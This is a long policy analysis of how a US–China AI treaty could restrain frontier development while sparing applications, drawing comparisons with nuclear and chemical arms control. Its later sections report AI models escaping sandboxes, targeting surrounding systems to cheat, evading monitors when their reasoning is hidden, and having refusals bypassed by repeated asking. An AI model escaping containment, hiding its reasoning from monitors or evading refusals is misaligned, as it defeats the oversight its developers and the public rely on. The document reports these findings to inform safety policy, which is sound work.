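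Judging models alone would leave a large gap. Kimi K3, for example, has almost no autonomy by itself because it does nothing until it receives a request, but a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step turns it into an agent. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine systems in use, and there may soon be millions of them.

Aguirre proposes requiring guarantees. An autonomous system would need a numerical estimate of the probability that it exceeds its permitted scope and a justification for that estimate, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. He hopes the justification can come from formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. He says this already works for short programs and simple properties.

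The factory could meet a modest version of this requirement. The program that sends its payments is short, so an engineer could perhaps prove that it never pays more than 50,000 yuan without a clerk's signature, whatever the AI model outputs. The proof would cover only the payment program, because nobody can yet prove much about how a large model will behave. Guarantees of this kind therefore suit agents with a few well-defined powers much better than agents that can run any code.

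### Products built on general models

On a podcast summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre described the AI systems of the time as largely tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". He wrote in his essay that humans were centrally involved in what most systems did. This is less true at the end of 2026, when Anthropic uses agents in most of its research and China has targets for adopting them. Aguirre's rule would have exempted nearly every product when he proposed it, but it might now restrict some of the most valuable ones.

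How much the restraint terms would burden China depends on how much of its industrial AI runs on general models. The official counts of users and registered services don't measure this, and neither was designed to cover the cameras and forecasting programs that factories used before chatbots existed.

Weld inspection and demand forecasting can run on narrow models. But most examples in China's May policy on agents, such as preparing court documents and managing public tenders, require a system to read varied documents and decide what to do next, which in practice means a general language model. Judging by these uses, an exemption for narrow models would probably protect a good deal of the AI already in Chinese factories, but little of what Beijing wants to add by 2030. The regulator could replace this guess with a figure by asking a sample of companies which model each of their AI products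 uses.

The draft's exemption for application research leaves more room for these products. Teaching V4-Pro a hospital's abbreviations does not improve its general abilities. But the company that sells the purchasing agent would want to train it to plan over weeks, recover from mistakes and use unfamiliar websites. Those skills would help almost any agent, so the technical body might well restrict the work, even though the company only wants to sell software to factories.

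### Safe and dangerous nuclear work

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear energy. In 1946 a board of consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to divide nuclear work into safe and dangerous activities. An international agency would have a monopoly on the dangerous ones, while countries and companies could carry out the safe ones fairly freely.

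The consultants gave no weight to an activity's declared purpose. They counted it as safe only if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. Using radioactive tracers in medicine met this test, but enriching uranium, producing plutonium and even mining uranium, which is many steps removed from a bomb, did not. The consultants thought that rivalry between nations would make inspection unworkable as the only safeguard, and that states therefore had to give up the legal right to do dangerous work.

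By this standard, a weld-inspection model is safe because no operator can make it write malware, but a hospital assistant built on a general model is not, because only its instructions and later training limit it to medicine.

Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants classed them as safe if they ran on denatured fuel. Denaturing means mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, so that the fuel is unsuitable for a bomb but can still generate power. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two isotopes because they react alike. The consultants estimated that a state that seized a reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

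The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946, and the public soon came to expect too much of denaturing. A press release on 9 April, filed under the same title, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), corrected that impression. In it, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A state would need one to three years to build and use plants to reverse it, but only some months if it already had the plants. In some cases, denatured material would still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

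Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is comparable to denaturing, but far easier to reverse. Aguirre expects that users can remove the safeguards from any powerful model once it is public and open to modification, so he favours strong restrictions on what developers release. This conflicts with the State Council's support for open-source AI. The draft treaty would let anyone use just under 10²² FLOP for further training without telling an inspector. That is enough to train V4-Flash on nearly 130 billion tokens, probably far more than removing the safeguards requires. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s could do that much training in about a week. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data would be closer to real denaturing, because somebody would then have to teach the model the missing skill.

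The consultants also recognised that safe reactors depended on dangerous plants for their fuel. Every kilowatt from a safe reactor implied about one more from a dangerous plant, so roughly half of all atomic power would have stayed under the international monopoly. Application developers likewise depend on somebody training a general model. They could use existing open-weight models for some years, but might then need the treaty's technical body to train a new one.

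The comparison with atomic energy fails on raw materials. The consultants thought control was feasible because uranium was indispensable, and they thought control would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but developers need fewer of them each year for the same result, and a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. The consultants' warning that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" applies even more strongly to AI. They concluded that only an agency with enough expertise to keep redrawing the line would deserve confidence.

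### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

The plan for an international monopoly was never carried out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, instead leaves nuclear plants under national control and relies on inspection. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on this treaty's and promise to preserve access to the benefits of AI, but they do not include a comparable right to AI applications.

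Beijing might well ask for such a right, and the history of enrichment suggests that negotiators should word it carefully. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment. Iran has long said that the right includes it, while American governments have generally denied this. The dispute is serious because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Enriching uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

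General models are in a similar position. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek had done about 85% of the computing for its reasoning model R1 when it finished V3, the general model it was built on. If a treaty guaranteed a right to AI applications, Beijing could argue that the right to a hospital assistant includes the right to train the model it runs on, and Washington could argue that it doesn't. A clearer clause could guarantee the right to run existing models and adapt them using up to a stated number of FLOP, and exclude from that right the training of new general models above the cap.

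Nuclear limits are easier to verify because inspectors can measure enrichment in a sample. The 2015 agreement with Iran could therefore set a limit of 3.67%, whereas no comparable instrument measures how dangerous a model is. But reactor fuel runs out, so a country that can't enrich uranium depends on foreign suppliers for as long as it runs reactors. A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, so China could give up the right to train larger general models and keep the ones it has, although those would slowly become outdated.

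### Chemicals and the test of quantity

Chemical weapons control is perhaps the closest parallel, since ordinary factories use ingredients that can also go into weapons. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published and enforced by the OPCW, defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the purpose, so a company can't justify holding a tonne of nerve agent by saying it is for research.

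The convention then spares small users through thresholds. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, for medical or other research, has no duty to declare it or accept inspections. For a less dangerous group, the rules depend on how much a site produces, processes or uses in a year:

| Chemical in the second group | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
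| The most sensitive | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

A plant that used 500 kilograms a year of an ordinary chemical from the middle row would fill in a form each year and receive no routine inspection. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), declarations can also cover organic chemicals outside the main lists, subject to thresholds. China has belonged to the convention since it took effect in 1997, so its chemical companies are used to filing declarations and receiving foreign inspectors.

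An AI treaty could also set a lower threshold for declaration than for inspection. It might require only a declaration for runs above 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires advance approval, and an inspection only above 10²³. A company could then train a 16-billion-parameter model on up to about a trillion tokens, ten times as many as under the draft, without a foreign inspector seeing its code. The United States and China would have to rely on each other's declarations for more runs, and they would have to lower both thresholds as methods improved.

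The test of quantity would also make a declared purpose easier to check. Suppose an insurer said it was training a model to process claims, but the model had 100 billion active parameters and its data included a trillion tokens of computer code. An inspector could reject the declaration without proving what the insurer really wanted. The test would be much less useful for the new general model sold to hospitals, because its developer can justify nearly any amount of text.

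Besides limiting each facility, the convention limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals at any time. A similar national limit in an AI treaty would help more with that case. It could cover the total compute that each country used for exempt training above the cap. With an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, China could train 20 driving models of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. A laboratory that disguised a frontier run as medicine would use up an allowance that carmakers wanted, so the carmakers would have good reason to complain.

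The allowance would still let one laboratory use all 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run, five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, so the treaty would also need a ceiling on each exempt run. Limits on amounts achieve less for AI than for chemicals because a developer can copy one exempt model onto thousands of computers on the day it finishes training, while the 100 grams of nerve agent that a laboratory makes do not multiply. Inspectors also cannot tell from a model's file alone what it will be able to do, whereas a chemist can identify a nerve agent from its structure.

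## Catastrophic capabilities under terms that spare applications

Exempting applications leaves people free to run, copy and adapt existing models. The harm a treaty can still prevent therefore depends on how dangerous those models already are and how much more dangerous their successors would be.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish several routes to catastrophe. A system may pursue the wrong goals, people may misuse a system that works as intended, an organisation may be careless, or competition may push everyone to deploy too early. They insist that each step along a route needs its own evidence, since a model that can break into a company's network may still be unable to cause mass deaths. By the same reasoning, a limit is useful if it blocks one essential step and there is no easy way round it.

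### Cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker starts with a foothold in the network and needs 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

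The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the rise from the earlier checkpoint's three completions of The Last Ones to six could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

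AISI noted that this jump came without a new model release. A treaty that capped only initial training runs would have permitted it. MIRI's separate limit on post-training might have stopped it, depending on how much further training Anthropic did.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored close to the most the test can measure. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, the length would grow about 34-fold during two years of treaty negotiations. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a limit on cyber capability becomes less useful the longer governments spend negotiating it.

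In September, OpenAI went further and gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

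OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and breaking out of a browser is far from shutting down a power grid. But OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate the rating, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Neither a cap on future training nor a research ban would remove these models, and an attacker with access to Astra doesn't need a better training method. At present, companies mainly protect against misuse by controlling who can use their models and for what. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. It reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into prohibited hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company uses separate monitoring to catch some of the rest. These protections work only while the company keeps the model's parameters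 to itself.

### How open-weight release spreads a capability

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

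AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

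If that pattern held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not make such a jump. AISI tested it with CAISI, its American counterpart, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models. It still outperformed GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder reports.

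Open models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

A compute cap might narrow the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scores 148 on the index, while Grok 4 scores 147 and used about 86 times as much compute. The margins of error overlap, and Grok 4 was an unusually inefficient model, but the comparison shows that developers can build capable models with modest compute. If a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP halted the leading American companies, open-weight developers could keep improving their models until they reached the same limit,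 and the most capable model the treaty allowed might then be one that anyone could download.

Such a cap would still limit the capability of the world's most advanced AI. But defenders would lose much of their current warning time. Today, a few companies get a new capability several months before everyone else and can help repair the software it threatens.

None of the three families of limits directly restricts publication. A separate rule could forbid developers from publishing any model that shows dangerous skills in testing. Chinese factories could keep every open model they already had and rent access to newer models from domestic cloud companies. With the rented models, they would lose some of the advantages of open models that AISI lists, such as running a model privately and knowing that no supplier can withdraw it. The rule would also conflict with the State Council's support for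 open-source AI.

### Biological and chemical weapons

For biology, the companies' assessments differ somewhat from the results of the best experiment. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 as a precaution. In its summary for another recent model, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the test. Dangerous knowledge is evidently not confined to the largest models, since Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work, as having reached CB-1, although it tested Haiku only with automated evaluations.

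Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. When experts tested it, the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier in September, below CB-2. That model made modest gains over its predecessor on automated tests, but experts found its ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor.

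The experiment gives a less alarming picture of what novices can do. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the experiment was harmless.

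The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and the AI group usually got further before getting stuck. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

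So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The models also date from mid-2025. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. No randomised trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

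The models in the trial often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, a mistake that newer ones may well avoid. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. A more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't help much with that. Anthropic's lower threshold also concerns people with basic technical training, who may get more out of a model than the trial's novices did.

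The trial and Anthropic's assessment can therefore both be right. Current models probably help most beginners modestly and people with some training rather more, but nobody has measured how much more. A training cap or research ban would not remove this help, because the models that give it already exist. Limits on agents would make little difference to someone who asks a model questions and does the laboratory work by hand.

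Controls outside AI may be the best way to stop a known weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory, so their trial did not test whether people could acquire the equipment and materials themselves. Suppliers can check who is buying synthetic DNA, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can count ingredients, no matter how good the buyer's AI model is.

Opus 5.5 still falls short in the originality and scientific judgement needed to design new weapons. Larger training runs or better methods might supply both, but a cap on training runs or a restriction on research could delay that.

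### Models trained on biology

Some of the most powerful tools for biological design learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text. An exemption for medicine or narrow models would cover these tools.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The counting rule gives

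6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice the draft treaty's cap. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴, slightly above the cap. The draft would therefore restrict the largest biological models, unless the technical body exempted them as medical technology, which it plausibly would. Both models would fit easily under a cap of 2 × 10²⁵.

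Evo 2 would pass a test for narrowness because it can't write an email or a computer program, but narrowness is no evidence that a model of genomes is safe. The Biden administration recognised this in its 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

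A chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner, whereas Evo 2 is of little use to anyone who can't interpret a genome and test a design. In 2025 specialists used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The research was legitimate and could help treat resistant infections, but it also suggests that such tools might one day help a well-equipped state programme design something harmful.

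Because of this risk, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and they found that the model performed poorly on them. But the model is open-weight, so others can train it further on the missing data, using much less compute than the original training. Even a low compute threshold would probably not catch this further training.

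A treaty could instead make the exemption depend on the training data. Developers could train on data from human proteins, crops and most bacteria without a licence, but would need one to include viruses that infect people. Most drug and farm research under AI Plus could continue unchanged, while vaccine researchers would have to apply for a licence. Inspectors would need to examine the data. This is easier for these models than for chatbots, because biologists can identify most sequences with a database search.

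General models are also gaining capabilities in this field. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on a test of designing proteins to a written specification, compared with 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. If general models keep improving at this, the data condition will have to apply to them too.

### Military and political misuse

A compute cap applies to armies as much as to companies, so it would slow the development of general-purpose models that commanders might use to plan campaigns or attack networks. It would not affect most drones, because a model that recognises tanks has to run on a small chip in the aircraft. Such a model may be no bigger than the factory models that even the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows.

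The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions could stop a machine from starting or escalating a war by itself, if the two governments made it precise enough. It would not prevent a leader from ordering an attack that AI had made more likely to succeed.

Political misuse is even harder to prevent with these limits. If a government wanted a model to read a thousand tokens of each citizen's messages every day, a country of 1.4 billion people would generate 1.4 trillion tokens a day to process. A model with V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters would need about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP a day, which about 850 H100s could supply at 50% utilisation. The model is already public, and a few data centres of ordinary size would be enough. The State Council's list of uses for AI in government includes public security, so an exemption for government applications might explicitly protect this use.

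Most repression, however cruel, doesn't amount to mass death or a lasting loss of human control. But Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route to such a loss of control, which can begin without any disaster. Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people have no realistic way to take those decisions back. They stress that delegation alone doesn't prove this is happening, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems.

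This danger comes from applications themselves, so a treaty that spares applications would do almost nothing to reduce it, and a 90% adoption target could make it worse. Rules on human approval would help only if officials really examined what they approved and departments kept enough trained staff to work without the system. These are domestic choices that China could make without Washington's agreement.

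### Loss of control over systems that improve themselves

Terms that spare applications are best suited to the danger of an AI system that improves itself until people can no longer control it. No such system seems to exist yet. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test that Anthropic built from real engineering problems its staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is not close to replacing them.

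Current models already show some of the behaviour that would be dangerous in a more capable system. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against its intentions from very low to low, after the summer's break-ins during testing. In Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes, Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary without permission in 1.5% of cases, all of them minor. OpenAI built a similar test with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

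That improvement is encouraging, but a model that behaves well in a known type of test may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic also tests whether its models can carry out a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it almost always caught Opus 5.5. On one test with the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, while the much weaker Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time. Control therefore depends heavily on models continuing to reason in words that a monitor can read.

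Building a system that improves itself would probably take large training runs, new methods or much automated research, and a hospital or steelworks needs none of these. Restrictions on research and its automation would therefore address this danger most directly, and a compute cap would help for a while.

Applications can still increase the damage if control fails. If most Chinese factories, banks and ministries ran agents built on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them at once. An escaped system would also find many more machines connected to agents authorized to spend money or change settings. Using several unrelated models in essential services would reduce this danger but be somewhat less convenient.

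### Where the money from applications goes

Critics of exemptions could object that applications pay for frontier work. A laboratory that sells assistants to hospitals can spend the profits on its next big training run. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost around $1 billion, not counting the experiments leading up to it. Alibaba already plans to spend some $18 billion a year on AI, and successful applications would help it justify spending more.

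If inspectors can enforce a compute cap, the laboratory can't spend the extra money on a larger training run. It would spend it on other things, such as hiring researchers, running efficiency experiments and doing more post-training. These activities weaken a cap because they can make models more capable without more compute, so the objection is most serious when a treaty limits compute but not research.

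Restricting applications would nevertheless be an expensive way to cut research budgets. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory earns $10 billion a year from applications and spends a fifth of it on frontier research. A rule that halved its sales would cut research by $1 billion, but customers would lose $5 billion worth of services, and probably more, since people usually value what they buy at more than its price. A direct limit on frontier research could make the same cut without reducing sales. A government that really wanted frontier AI could also use tax money to replace the revenue lost to a restriction on applications.

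The link between applications and frontier work may be weaker in China. V4-Pro's very low prices suggest that DeepSeek earns little per token, although low prices don't always mean low profits. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run its open-weight models without paying it anything. While chips are scarce, chips used to serve factories can't also be used to train the next model. The link could strengthen if chips became plentiful, or if a developer stopped publishing its best models and charged more for them.

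The case for sparing applications rests on the idea that restraint matters most for systems that don't exist yet. Those systems have no customers, so a government that gives them up loses only future improvements, not existing services. Existing models have also been in use for months or years without causing a catastrophe.

This argument is good when applied to self-improving systems and new biological weapons, because even the best current models fall short of the dangerous capabilities in their developers' own tests. It is poor when applied to cyberattacks, because OpenAI thinks the dangerous capability already exists, and open-weight developers may reproduce it before any treaty takes effect. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about models released only in September.

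Exempting applications has a drawback, because their revenue funds research. But that is a reason to limit frontier research directly rather than to restrict the use of AI in hospitals and factories. Limits on frontier research would not address the dangers that existing models already pose.

### Dangers against limits

The table assumes that existing models stay in use, applications are exempt, and new training is capped near the size of the largest Chinese runs.

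| Danger | Compute cap | Restrictions on AI research and its automation | Limits on autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over self-improving systems | Some delay, because larger runs are one way to build such a system; better methods shorten the delay | Large effect, because they slow the loop that drives the danger | Containment makes escape less likely but doesn't stop the system improving |
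| Cyberattacks with existing models | None, because Mythos Preview and Astra are already trained | Almost none, because attackers need no new methods | Containment prevents some accidents; a deliberate attacker ignores the rules |
| Cyberattacks with stronger models | Some delay, but post-training and longer inference also improve hacking | Moderate effect if they cover post-training; hacking skill also comes with ordinary coding skill | Containment protects outsiders during testing but not after criminals get the model |
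| Known biological and chemical weapons | None, because existing models already give what help they can | Almost none, because the knowledge is already in those models | Little, because a person asks the questions and does the laboratory work |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Some delay, because current models lack originality and judgement that larger runs might add | Some delay for general models; biological research itself stays legal | Little, because experts can approve every step themselves |
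| Misuse of specialised biological models | Little, because they fit under the cap; even the draft's lower cap might exempt them as medical technology | Little, because developers can train on new data with known methods | None, because the model acts only when a scientist uses it |
| Military misuse | Slows general planning and hacking systems; most drones use small models | Slows new general models, but secret military laboratories are the hardest to inspect | Human control could stop a machine from escalating a war, but not a leader from starting one |
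| Repression and loss of human authority | None, because existing models are good enough | None, because adapting them counts as an application | Human approval helps only if officials can and do refuse |

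## Packages of terms and Beijing's objections

No single limit addresses every danger, and some limits soon fail without another to support them. Negotiators would therefore bargain over combinations. Three of them cover most of the range:

- Conduct rules. Each country reports serious incidents, tests models before release and keeps people in control of grave decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Developers may still make models as capable as they can.
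- A freeze. Developers may not exceed the size of today's largest training runs, and may hand over only a limited share of their AI research to AI systems.
- The full halt in MIRI's draft treaty, which combines a low cap, a ban on research into better methods and a register of nearly all AI chips. Scher and colleagues say it might have to last for decades.

| | Conduct rules | Freeze | Full halt |
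|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change what they do | Frontier developers and armed forces | A few frontier developers and the owners of very large clusters | Anyone who trains general models, studies AI methods or owns more than 16 H100s |
| What foreign inspectors see | Incident reports, perhaps test results | Large clusters, and how laboratories use agents in research | Nearly all clusters, plus code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP |
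| Cost to Chinese applications | Very small | Small for a few years | Large, and larger each year |
| What continues | Everything | Research by people, post-training, all use of existing models | Use and light adaptation of existing models |

### How the terms depend on one another

Governments could quickly adopt conduct rules alone, but the rules would need shared definitions. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gong Ke has suggested Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents companies must report. Otherwise an American laboratory might report every escape from a sandbox while a Chinese one reported only break-ins with a victim, and neither government could tell whose models behaved worse. The testing rule would also have to require tests before a company used a model internally, not only before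 it sold one, because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened before release.

The two parts of a freeze, a cap on training compute and a limit on automating AI research, support each other. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year when people do the research, but would increase tenfold every year if AI did it. After three years, a developer at the cap could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute in the first case, and 1,000 times as much in the second. The limit on automation therefore does much to keep the cap effective. Without the cap, companies could make up for slower research by paying for bigger training runs.

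Inspection would be fairly light. If the cap were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, exceeding it within three months would take about 130,000 H100s. Inspectors could therefore ignore hospitals' server rooms and nearly all commercial data centres.

But a 27-fold improvement is still large, and governments that wanted the freeze to last would eventually have to lower the cap or restrict efficiency research by people. Either step would put more than a small burden on applications, because a lower cap would affect carmakers and robot companies, and a research ban would affect nearly every Chinese user of AI. Once the cap fell to 10²⁴, inspectors would also have to cover server rooms. A three-year freeze might end before governments had to take any of these steps, but a fifteen-year one would not.

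Scher and colleagues accept that no government will sign their agreement immediately, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting from present conditions. An applications-focused state should care about the order of those stages. It would make sense for states to declare their large clusters before agreeing to a freeze, since nobody could verify a freeze without those declarations, and to adopt the low cap and the research ban after the freeze. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, before the September talks, suggests an even gentler start, in which the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

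Introducing the terms in stages would give inspectors practice and let each government see whether the other complies, but it would also create pressure to continue. By the time Beijing had to decide on a research ban, it would already have told Washington where its big clusters were, and refusing to go further might look like preparation to cheat. Beijing could protect itself by insisting that each stage require a new vote in the treaty's executive council, where it would have a veto.

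The other difficulty with stages is that they take time. Scher and colleagues warn that while governments delay, chips will spread and AI may speed up its own development. They estimate that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer in another country reached the frontier, and they propose export controls and sanctions to prevent this. China would then presumably have to refuse chips to some of the countries it hopes to supply, as it would even under a freeze that lasted long enough.

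### What Americans have proposed

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they would prepare for it by defining the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

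This could almost be a plan for an applications-focused state. One of its criteria is that an intervention should hardly slow the diffusion of existing AI, and preferably speed it up. But it also recommends extending the American lead over China, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations.

Anthropic's chief executive made the proposal that drew most of the Chinese replies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that actually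 deceive and cheat, which they could not do in 2023.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so the evaluators could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

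On 30 November Amodei added an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or deploying it internally, and the government could block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, describes this as a wait before deployment. The difference would matter to a hospital, which could use the model immediately under the first rule but not the second. Common Dreams' version fits better with Amodei's description of the measure as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

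The wait would slow the research loop without stopping it. In Burtsev's example, where a development cycle takes six months and gains double in 23 months, an extra two or three months per cycle would lengthen the doubling time to between 31 and 35 months. Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to Faisal, it is using the time to improve security and clean up its training data.

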